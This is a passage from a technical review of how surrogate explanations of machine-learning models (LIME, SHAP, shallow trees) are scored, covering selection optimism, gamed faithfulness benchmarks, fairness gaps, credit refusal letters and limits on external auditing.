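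Bellatrex's results on real outcomes don't settle the matter, because it looks up the forest's output for each test case before choosing the rules, and anything that reproduces a forest's outputs will also reproduce its C statistic. On 24 yes-or-no datasets, Bellatrex's average C statistic was 0.847, compared with 0.855 for the full forests and 0.758 for small forests with as many trees as Bellatrex had rules. Its explanations were short, averaging 1.7 rules and 8.6 questions in total.

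*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates the choice of LIME's kernel width. A wider kernel usually lowers R² but makes the coefficients more stable, so they change less when LIME runs again on new samples. The analyst sets an acceptable R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that achieves it. On medical data, it tried ten random widths and then 30 more, using the earlier results to choose each one. The search penalises an R² above the target as much as one equally far below it, so with a target of 0.9, 0.97 ranks no higher than 0.83. OptiLIME computes R² on the weighted samples that LIME used for fitting, so changing the width also changes how much each sample counts towards the score.

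The method relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. This held in the researchers' one-feature example, but it fails for the target x³ − x at x = 0, where the true slope is −1. Widths of about 0.74 and 2.25 both give an R² of 0.3, but the surrogate's slope is −0.35 at the narrower width and 1.15 at the wider one. An analyst who asks for 0.3 and takes the largest width therefore gets the wrong sign. Asking for 0.9 avoids the problem here, because only a width of 0.46 achieves it, giving a slope of −0.71.

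*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) describes AutoXAI, a program that chooses the explanation method as well as its settings. One test compared LIME with a version of SHAP on a neural network that predicted diabetes progression, using data on 442 patients. AutoXAI gave each candidate three scores. Robustness measures how little the explanation changes when the patient's data change slightly. Agreement measures how closely the explanation predicts the change in the network's output when the program adds noise to the inputs. Shortness depends on how many features the explanation uses. AutoXAI put the three scores on a common scale, weighted them 1, 2 and 0.5, and searched for the highest overall score in 25 rounds.

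| Features in LIME's explanation | Robustness | Agreement | Shortness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The winning explanation uses one feature and has the worst agreement of the three. If the weight on shortness had been 0.48 instead of 0.5, the explanation with three features would have won. Cugny and colleagues advise users to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing. This is sensible because few users could justify a weight of 0.5 over 0.48.

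### How much the best score overstates

Suppose an analyst builds fifty surrogates of the bank's model, and each truly agrees with the model on 85% of applicants. The analyst scores each surrogate on 500 held-out applicants and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.016

If the errors are independent, the largest of fifty will be about 2.25 standard errors above zero on average. The expected best score is therefore 0.85 + 2.25 × 0.016, or about 0.886. Because all fifty surrogates are equally good, the extra 0.036 is entirely selection optimism, the amount by which the best score among many candidates overstates that candidate's true score.

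The errors are independent only if each surrogate is tested on a different set of 500 applicants. Analysts normally test every surrogate on the same 500, so an easy sample raises all the scores together and doesn't favor any one surrogate. If the scores of any two surrogates have a correlation of r, selection optimism is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, it halves to 0.018, and the expected best score is 0.868. The correlation would be that high if each surrogate were wrong on 15% of applicants and any two were both wrong on 12%.

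Sharing test cases also makes it easier to tell which surrogate is better. With the same correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference between two scores is half as large as with separate samples. AutoXAI reuses its noisy inputs and the target's outputs from one round to the next. Cugny and colleagues did this to save computing time, but it should also make the comparison more precise.

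Usually some candidates really are better than others, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the fifty true agreement rates vary around 85% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, the same as the chance error. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 90.1% on average, but the true agreement of the surrogate with that score will be about 87.5%, so only about half of the five-point gain is real.

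Selection optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied models that predict the results of expensive experiments, such as tests of new materials. They showed that if the prediction errors average zero and have a spread of σ, the highest of N predictions overstates the true result by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. They also found cases in which the overstatement grows in proportion to √(ln N). For the bank's surrogates, trying 5,000 candidates instead of fifty would raise the optimism from 0.036 to only about 0.06.

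An analyst can allow for the search by widening the margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin for the best of k candidates on n test cases:

margin = √( ln(k/0.05) / (2n) )

With 95% confidence, the winner's true agreement is at least its score minus this margin. For 500 cases, the margin is 0.055 for a single surrogate chosen beforehand and 0.083 for the best of fifty. The bound holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated. If the best of fifty surrogates scores 0.886, the analyst can therefore claim a true agreement of at least 0.803, but not the 0.831 that the smaller margin would give.

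The other remedy is to score the winner again on applicants who played no part in the search. Its expected score is then its true agreement, 0.85, and the margin for a single surrogate applies. With another 500 applicants, that margin is 0.055, so the guarantee is 0.795, no stronger than before. But the bank's model can label any application, so the analyst can easily use 10,000. The margin then falls to 0.012 and the guarantee rises to about 0.838. To check accuracy to the same standard, the bank would have to wait for 10,000 loans to end.

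Ma and Zhao recommend the same separation for experiments, even though each true evaluation may require a laboratory. Predictions can guide the search freely, but only true evaluations should count towards the reported result. The final sample can be used only once. If the analyst sees a score of 0.85, looks for a better surrogate and scores it on the same 10,000 applicants, those applicants have become part of the search.

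### What a fresh sample cannot repair

Fresh data correct for luck. They don't help if the search has changed the test, because the new sample will have the same fault.

The neighbourhood is the easiest thing to change. Visani and colleagues used OptiLIME to explain a model's predictions of death risk for two people, aiming for an R² of about 0.9 for both. It set a narrower kernel for the 49-year-old than for the 65-year-old, probably because the model's output curved more sharply there. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 0.79 points for the younger person and 3.56 for the older one. Although the scores are equal, part of this difference may come from the kernel, because each figure is an average over a neighbourhood of a different size.

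A search can also favour easy inputs. The loan tree matched the bank's model much better for salaried applicants than for the self-employed, so an analyst who can redefine the evaluation distribution can raise the score by leaving out the self-employed. The improvement would hold on a fresh sample of salaried applicants.

*ExplainReduce* makes this choice more openly. It reduces hundreds of local surrogates to a handful. One version maximises coverage, the share of cases for which at least one of the chosen surrogates comes within a set tolerance of the target. A narrow miss counts the same as a huge one, so the search gains nothing by reducing the largest errors unless it brings them within the tolerance, but readers can see from the coverage what share of cases the explanation leaves out. Another version minimises the average loss, so the size of a miss does count. Both versions match each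 case to the surrogate that fits it best, so again some of the agreement may be due to chance. If five unrelated surrogates each came within the tolerance on half the cases, at least one of them would do so on 97%.

Longer surrogates, by contrast, often do match the target better. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra used three times as many terms as the analyst's surrogate and left less variation unexplained. Testing on fresh data would presumably confirm such a gain, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could read the longer surrogate. It also wouldn't show which surrogate to use when several score equally well but have different coefficients. A search among surrogates that agree closely with the target can even return one that hides discrimination.

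An average score is also a poor test of a surrogate that someone will use to make choices. If the bank uses a surrogate to advise refused applicants and always recommends the change with the largest predicted benefit, it tends to pick changes whose benefit the surrogate overestimates. Ma and Zhao proved that a model's R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 while its top-ranked option is the worst one available. In their experiments, the rank correlation between R² and the loss from trusting the model's choices was as low as 0.33 in one setting. A test that imitated actual use, by checking the option the model picked from a random set, tracked performance much better, with correlations of at least 0.80. The bank could easily run a similar test by making each recommended change to the application and querying its own model.

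### Scores that rise while the explanation stays the same

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a faithfulness score may have little to do with the explanation. The paper studied methods that highlight the words behind a text classifier's output. One common score, comprehensiveness, measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence. The deletion leaves a text unlike anything people write, so the score depends on how the classifier treats inputs it would never receive in normal use.

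Hsia and colleagues changed the classifier's behaviour only on those unnatural texts. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's predictions and the highlighted words did not change on ordinary reviews. After the change, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than any real method had scored before. An analyst who builds surrogates normally can't alter the target as these researchers did. But LIME also queries its target on records that no real person could have, so its scores may depend on similarly irrelevant behaviour.

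Later work showed that the model need not be changed. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods of marking the pixels that matter most when a model classifies a handwritten digit. Each method is scored by hiding the pixels it marked and measuring the effect on the model's output. Researchers commonly hide pixels with random noise or by blurring them. In this table, a lower score is better.

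| Method | Score with noise | Score with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks last with noise and first with blurring. A researcher who tried both and reported only one could make either that method or saliency appear best. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under many reasonable settings and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to get a desired result by picking one setting.

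Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, optimized explanations for faithfulness scores. They generated explanations with existing methods, kept those that did well on ten faithfulness metrics, and trained a neural network to produce similar ones. The training also rewarded a high correlation between the importance of a group of features and the effect of removing it. Their network had the best overall result on the same ten metrics across 12 tasks. This shows that the training worked, but it is the circular kind of evidence that Dembinsky and colleagues warn about.

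Guo and colleagues also offered a theoretical defence, a proof that one explanation can be the best on all ten metrics at once. The proof assumes that some set of importance scores gives the highest possible correlation for every collection of removals. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which no such scores exist.

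The example has four features, A, B, C and D, and a model that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the output by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Shanklin and colleagues compared three explanations, each of which gives every feature an importance score and so has two top-ranked features.

| Top two features | Error in predicting single removals | Output with only these two | Fall in output without these two |
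|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Three published criteria give their best scores to different explanations of the same output. The explanation that ranks A and B highest scores best on infidelity because it perfectly predicts the effect of each single removal. The one that ranks B and C highest scores best on sufficiency because keeping only those two preserves the most output. The one that ranks C and D highest scores best on comprehensiveness because removing those two reduces the output most.

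The example also contradicts the assumption behind *DeepFaith*'s proof. Removing A changes the output more than removing C, and removing B changes it more than removing D. Any importance scores that put these removals in the right order must give A and B a higher total than C and D. But removing C and D together lowers the output by 19, while removing A and B together lowers it by only 14, so no single set of scores can put every removal in the right order.

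Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such criteria in a common form and found that they differ in which inputs they compare, what change in output they count as a success, and how they combine the results. The researchers concluded that the disagreement is not measurement error. "Faithful" means that an explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but a list of important features doesn't specify which claim it makes. It could mean that changing these features would change the output, or that these features alone would be enough to produce it. Someone has to choose the claim based on how people will use the explanation.

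Their main case is the letter that an American lender must send to a refused applicant. They examined a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, for choosing the reasons in the letter. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score, and divides it among the possible reasons using the same game-theory rule as SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either problem in the letter. If the record of credit use was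 wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking each problem by the effect of correcting it alone isn't always better. If the model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither problem. Both rankings describe the same model correctly, and a higher score for one wouldn't show which the letter should use.

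### Why agreement is still the right goal for fitting

It is still reasonable to optimise agreement when fitting a surrogate. A surrogate whose outputs differ from the target's can't be a correct account of those outputs, so *BELLATREX* is right to call fidelity a necessary condition. Hsia and colleagues likewise do not object to competition for a higher score. Reducing the error on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, required real advances in computer vision, and they object that scores on the explanation benchmarks could rise without any such advances.

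Some tuning improves a surrogate without changing what it is meant to explain. LIME's default settings include a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues found that with a narrow kernel, the weights on most samples become so small that the penalty dominates the fit and distorts the slope. Removing the penalty raised R² in the same neighbourhood, and the line followed the target more closely.

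A low score is also a good reason to reject a surrogate, provided the evaluation distribution is the one the explanation is about. Selection optimism raises the best score, so a low best score is even stronger grounds for rejection. If the best of fifty surrogates agrees with the target on 70% of 500 cases, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that none of the fifty has a true agreement rate above 78.3%. The analyst can then stop adjusting settings and try a different form of surrogate, or tell the bank that no simple surrogate of this kind is adequate.

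### A procedure for choosing a surrogate

The analyst needs to make the decisions that define the test before seeing any scores.

1. Write down the claim that the explanation will make and choose the region to match. For a refusal letter, this might be the applicant and people who only just qualified. One of the methods in the US regulator's commentary compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.
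2. Set a limit on length, such as five features or three levels of questions, based on what the reader can follow.
3. Fix the score, its reference predictor, any weights, and the groups that need separate scores. If several settings are equally reasonable, use all of them and average the ranks.
4. Set aside one sample for comparing candidates and a larger one for the final score. Use the same comparison sample for every candidate.
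5. Search as widely as the limits allow and record every candidate, including the abandoned ones.
6. Score the winner once on the final sample. Report that score with its margin, the number of candidates, and the region and length limit.

The number of surrogates tried matters even when the chosen one is scored on fresh data. *X Hacking* (2024) describes searching through models of acceptable accuracy for one whose explanation supports a desired story, and treats this as a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. A reader who knows that the analyst tried 500 surrogates can ask what the other 499 looked like. The analyst can instead adjust the score for the breadth of the search, for instance with a penalty for choosing among many feature sets, but the reader still needs the count to judge whether the penalty was large enough.

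The report should also describe the surrogates that scored just below the best one. On a shared sample of 500 applicants, with the correlation of 0.75 used above, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.011. A surrogate that scores one percentage point lower may therefore be just as good. If that surrogate gives a different reason for refusals, the bank should query its model on cases where only one of the two reasons applies before it sends any letters.

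## Credit and court data: one score, unequal explanations

A surrogate can have a high average score and still be little better than guesswork for a whole group of people. Suppose it gives the same label as the bank's model for 95% of applicants, and one applicant in ten is self-employed. If it matches the model for every salaried applicant, it matches for only half of the self-employed:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

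More generally, if overall agreement is A and a group makes up a share p of the inputs, agreement within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − A)/p. An analyst would need 99% overall agreement to guarantee 90% agreement for a tenth of the applicants without scoring them separately. For a twentieth of the applicants, agreement could be zero even with 95% overall, which is how the surrogate in the two-input example could be wrong about every self-employed applicant.

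### An audit of four datasets

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a shallow decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the models received the attribute being compared, which was either sex or race.

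They used two measures. The first is the difference between overall agreement and agreement for the group with the lowest agreement. The second, which they call the mean fidelity gap, is the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups. The table gives the mean fidelity gap for the neural networks, in percentage points of label agreement.

| Outcome predicted | People | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
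|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 48,842 | two sexes | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | two sexes | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | two racial groups | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The gaps were smaller for the logistic regressions, at most 4.5 points. The median gap across both kinds of target model was about 2 points. The worst result was on the law student data, where LIME's agreement for one racial group was 21.4 points below its average. That figure is uncertain because the test set had only about 2,000 students in five groups of very unequal size, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below its true value.

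SHAP had no gaps, but only because the researchers compared each local surrogate with the target on the person whose output it explained, and SHAP's contributions add up to that output by construction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features.

The largest gap in the table reflects lower agreement for men, not women. LIME's agreement for the worse-served sex was 20.6 points below the other's but only 6.9 points below the average, so that sex must make up about two-thirds of the records, which in this census data means men. Few of the women earned over $50,000, so the network probably answered "no" for nearly all of them, and a surrogate can easily match a constant answer. The gap between the sexes was only 3.0 points on the C statistic, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

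An appendix to *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* lists the worst-served group for each tree and additive model. In 7 of the 16 cases, that group was the majority. An analyst who checks only the smallest group could therefore miss the problem.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar differences in language models. The researchers applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and scored the explanations for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Scores for male and female texts differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons, and by at least a fifth of a standard deviation in 54.8%. The differences persisted when they trained models from scratch on sentence pairs identical except for words like "he" and "she".

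Those sentence pairs are a strange test, however, because the model's task was to identify the gender as "male" or "female," and a classifier can easily treat its two answers differently. The test on defendants' records, which the researchers had converted to text, is closer to a real use. In that test, the two standard faithfulness scores differed by gender in 63% of runs. But the men's and women's records also differed in other ways, so gender itself may not be the cause.

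### What retraining repaired

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by fitting each surrogate twice, the second time giving more weight to the made-up people from LIME that it had got wrong. They could not give more weight to one group directly because these made-up people have no recorded sex or race. The method reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one or two points remained in some cases.

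For the trees, the researchers repeated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most datasets, and it made the gap considerably larger for the logistic regression on intensive-care patients. A shallow tree has only a few splits, so extra examples of a group help little if no splits are left for that group.

Changing the target seemed to work better. The researchers trained a network to predict whether students would pass the bar while making its predictions less dependent on race, and the tree's gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But they had also stopped balancing passes and failures in the training data. In the appendix, the gap is 3.9 points for an ordinary network trained without balancing, so the fairness training probably accounts for about half of the fall. The fairness training also made the network much worse at predicting who would pass,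 with a C statistic of 0.62 instead of 0.83.

To estimate the harm from unequal explanations, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. When the prediction is right, a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of a correct decision from 92.8% to 90%. When the prediction is wrong, a poor explanation raises that chance from 65% to 68%, because the officer is more likely to doubt the prediction. The researchers estimated that gaps in explanation quality could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. The simulation shows how harm could arise, but it is weak evidence of the amount, because the researchers took the figures for good explanations from a study of beer reviews and assumed those for poor explanations.

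### Using a surrogate to check for discrimination

Unequal errors matter in another way if an auditor uses the surrogate to find out whether the target treats two groups differently. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a simple identity:

difference between groups in the surrogate = difference in the target + difference in average error

The error here is the surrogate's output minus the target's, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose the bank's model gives self-employed applicants an average default risk of 0.30 and salaried applicants 0.20. If the surrogate is on average 0.06 too low for the self-employed and 0.02 too high for the salaried, its averages are 0.24 and 0.22, and the gap between the groups shrinks from ten percentage points to two.

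Errors that cancel out within each group don't affect a comparison of group averages. On the income data, LIME's label agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average signed error differed by only 0.8. The surrogates could therefore give nearly the right average difference between men and women while being much less reliable for individual men. An auditor comparing groups needs a different score from a refused applicant who wants to know whether their own explanation is reliable.

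A high overall score doesn't answer the auditor's question either. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) studied copies of neural networks trained on American census data. Among copies that closely matched the original, the researchers could find a competing copy that gave a different answer for up to 10% of people. The choice of copy also changed estimates of how differently the model treated Black and white people.

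### Choosing by the average or by the worst group

Picking the surrogate with the best average can widen a gap, because a small group has little influence on the average. Suppose the bank has two candidates:

| Surrogate | Salaried (90% of applicants) | Self-employed (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 60% | 92.4% |
| B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% |

An analyst who maximises overall agreement picks A and gets a gap of 36 points instead of 7. With these shares, a one-point gain for the salaried outweighs any loss of less than nine points for the self-employed.

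If the bank chooses by the worst-served group, it picks B. Among 1,000 applicants, B matches the model for 25 more of the self-employed and 36 fewer of the salaried, so the bank has 11 more mismatches in total. Many people would accept that increase, but the loss of agreement can be far larger. In the two-input example, where a loan helps salaried applicants and hurts the self-employed, the linear surrogate with the smallest worst-group error is the constant 0, which treats both groups equally but explains nothing to either. A separate surrogate for each group would match the model perfectly.

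Balagopalan and colleagues expect a trade-off between raising overall agreement and narrowing the gap between groups. Where one occurs, they suggest choosing the explanation that does best for the group where agreement is lowest. But their retraining had no significant effect on overall agreement. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that average quality and equality improved together after researchers trained a language model to hide demographic information and to rely on the words that people had marked as reasons. However, the study measured quality by overlap with the marked words, and an explanation can match those words without reflecting what the model relied on.

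Measuring agreement for the worst group also requires a larger sample. If 50 of 500 held-out applicants are self-employed, the top score among fifty equally good surrogates would overstate agreement for that group by about 11 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the whole sample. The bank can largely avoid this error by testing the surrogates on thousands of self-employed applicants, if it has their applications.

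Even if explanations agreed with the model equally well for every group, they would not necessarily be equally useful. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that people in every group must also be able to understand an explanation and act on it. An explanation that advises a credit applicant to reduce debt is of little use if the applicant cannot do so, even if it describes the model well.

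### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not use surrogates for high-stakes decisions. Rudin reasoned that "explanations must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched its target perfectly, nobody would need the target. A surrogate that agrees with its target 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who don't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Rudin recommended making the decision with a model that people can read instead.

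Agreement of 90% is a weaker reason to distrust the surrogate in every case than it seems, because the bank can run a refused applicant through both models and see whether they agree. This check finds every mismatch in outputs but misses cases where the surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason, so far more than 10% of the explanations could be wrong.

Rudin makes this second point with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model may have used race to make up for nonlinear relationships it couldn't represent. Rudin concludes that COMPAS may not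 depend on race beyond those correlations, but this is unconfirmed because the company keeps the formula secret.

An alternative to explaining a complex model such as COMPAS is to use a simpler one. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error.

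**Is a readable model accurate enough?** Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful features, and the models explained in the audit support this. The logistic regression predicted real outcomes better than the neural network on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, income, the network's C statistic was only 0.7 points higher. Nearly all of the largest explanation gaps therefore came from networks that predicted little or no better than the logistic regression. Among the stroke models, too, the simplest predicted as well as any other.

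This is not true of every problem. The networks in Craven and Shavlik's experiments beat the trees fitted directly to the data on all four tasks, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images. A logistic regression with dozens of inputs may also be too long for an applicant to follow. Rudin allows that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box but had not encountered such a decision.

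A refused applicant or an outside auditor cannot choose which model the bank uses. Rudin recognises that companies profit from secret models and sees policy as the only way to change this. Until policy changes, a surrogate may be the only description of the model an outsider can get.

The bank itself could compromise by using a hybrid model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes systems in which a short list of rules decides the cases it can handle and a black box decides the rest. Applicants covered by the rules get an exact explanation. But the share of applicants covered is another average, and the self-employed could make up most of those left to the black box.

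An explanation doesn't have to be right every time to help someone look for faults in a model. They can check each lead against the model itself, so a wrong explanation wastes time but does little other harm. GPT-6 Astra's audits of the stroke models were useful in this way, even though many of their reports were unreliable. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed more than 160 people explanations in four styles and found that different styles were better at exposing different kinds of unfairness, such as a bias throughout the model or inconsistent treatment of particular cases. Rudin's objection is much stronger when the explanation goes straight to the person affected.

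### Letters to refused borrowers

American lenders must send such explanations. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In an endnote, it added that because surrogates and similar methods only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

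The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong reason to rely on non-binding documents. It identified no error in this circular and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

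The withdrawal removed the only explicit statement in these documents about validating approximations. It didn't remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it. Under the regulation and its official commentary:

- The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.
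- Besides listing only factors that its system scored, a lender may not leave out any that was a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant.
- Ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if the model used a different one.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns these letters. Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat the duty as current law.

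One change relevant to unequal explanations is that the new rule drops the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more, whatever the lender intended. A lender whose letters are less accurate for one group would presumably be harder to challenge on that ground. Each inaccurate letter would still break the notice rule, because the lender has a duty to each applicant and can't defend an inaccurate letter by showing that its letters are accurate on average.

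Lenders can avoid some of the approximation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies much the same procedure as the Wells Fargo researchers, but to six blocks of inputs, which leaves only 64 ways to combine two people's data. The lender can run them all and get an exact result without a surrogate. But the result depends on which approved applicants the lender compares with, and it may not identify a reason specific enough for the letter. If the credit card block counts most, for example, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

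When lenders update their models, the reasons in their letters can change. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats large changes in explanations between model versions as a compliance risk. Such changes are a useful warning sign, but stable reasons can still be inaccurate. If the new model relies on different factors, the letters should change, and a lender that kept the old reasons for consistency would be breaking the rule.

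## Checking local explanations from outside

A bank can query its own model freely, but a refused applicant has only one decision and one explanation. Even a consumer group that collected thousands of decision letters would have only the cases that happened to arise. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many such cases an outsider needs in order to check whether a provider's explanations agree with its model. They considered outsiders who distrust the provider, because it controls both the model and the explanation method and could adjust either to make its decisions look fair.

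### Regions, rules and locality

They treat a local explanation as a region R around the input and a simple rule g for the decisions inside it. For one refused applicant, the region might be people in their thirties who earn €25,000 to €35,000, and the rule might be that the bank refuses anyone in that group whose debt exceeds 40% of income. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model f give different decisions:

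L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and wants to know what share of applicants received an explanation with a local loss at or above it:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

An average would be less informative, because an average loss of 5% could mean either that every explanation is slightly wrong or that one applicant in ten received an explanation that is wrong for half the people it covers.

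A provider can make the local loss zero by shrinking the region to the applicant alone, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also measure the share of all cases that fall inside each region. The smallest share is the locality, λ. If the narrowest explanation covers one applicant in a thousand, λ is 0.001.

Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, fits this scheme well because it defines its region explicitly, as a range for each feature, and the model nearly always gives the same answer within that region. LIME and gradient methods fit less well because they only imply a region. SHAP does not fit at all, because it has no clear region or local rule.

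### Why small regions need so much data

The auditor in this theory is passive. They receive a random sample of cases, with the decision and the explanation for each, and cannot ask about anyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple method that works if the sample is large enough:

1. Split the cases into two parts.
2. For each explanation in one part, find the cases from the other part that fall inside its region.
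3. If there are enough of them, count how often the rule gets the model's decision wrong.
4. Report the share of these explanations whose error exceeds γ.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 cases inside a region are enough to estimate its local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the region covers 5% of applicants, the auditor needs about 14,800 cases to expect that many. If it covers 0.1%, the auditor needs 740,000. The same cases can test every explanation, so checking more letters adds little to the total. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of cases that suffices is

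n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the error the auditor will accept in the share of bad explanations, and γ·ε₁ is the error they will accept in each local loss. When the regions are small, the second term dominates, and halving λ doubles it.

Combining one or two cases from each of many regions may not reveal how many explanations are bad. In a simplified example, one bank's rules disagree with the model for 10% of the people in every region, while another's disagree for 20% of the people in half the regions and for nobody in the rest. If an explanation is bad when it disagrees with the model for more than 15% of people, none of the first bank's explanations is bad and half of the second bank's are. But if an auditor sees only one case per region, each case has a 10% chance of being a mismatch at either bank, so the auditor could not tell the banks apart even with a million cases. Two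 cases per region would begin to distinguish them, because both cases would be mismatches in 1% of regions at the first bank and 2% at the second.

The general proof uses more elaborate lists of error rates, so that even several cases per region reveal nothing. With both tolerances at 2%, the auditor learns nothing about which list applies until some region contains at least 12 cases. The resulting lower bound covers every auditing method and almost any mix of inputs. Writing ε for the larger tolerance, some model and explanation method will defeat the auditor at least a third of the time if

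n ≤ c₀ / (ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed again grow roughly as 1/λ.

This theorem covers the worst case, and a particular bank's explanations may be much easier to check. The constants in the proof are also weak. For a locality of 1 in 20,000 and tolerances of 2%, they show only that samples of up to about 80 cases are too small. The theorem is better evidence for how fast the required sample size grows than for any particular size.

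### Three concentric spheres

How small the regions must be depends on the target and the form of the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a case where accurate linear explanations need extremely small regions. The data have d features and lie on three spheres with the same centre, with a third of the points on each. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are very slightly smaller and larger. The classifier outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. To explain a point on the outer sphere, the provider may choose any linear rule and any ball containing the point as the region.

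If the ball is large, we can pair each point on the middle sphere with the point directly outside it on the outer sphere. The two points have different correct answers, but they are so close together that a flat boundary rarely passes between them. The rule gets one point wrong in at least two-thirds of the pairs, so it is wrong on at least one third of the paired points. These pairs, or similar ones formed with the inner sphere, make up at least half of the data in the ball, so the rule is wrong on at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of that data.

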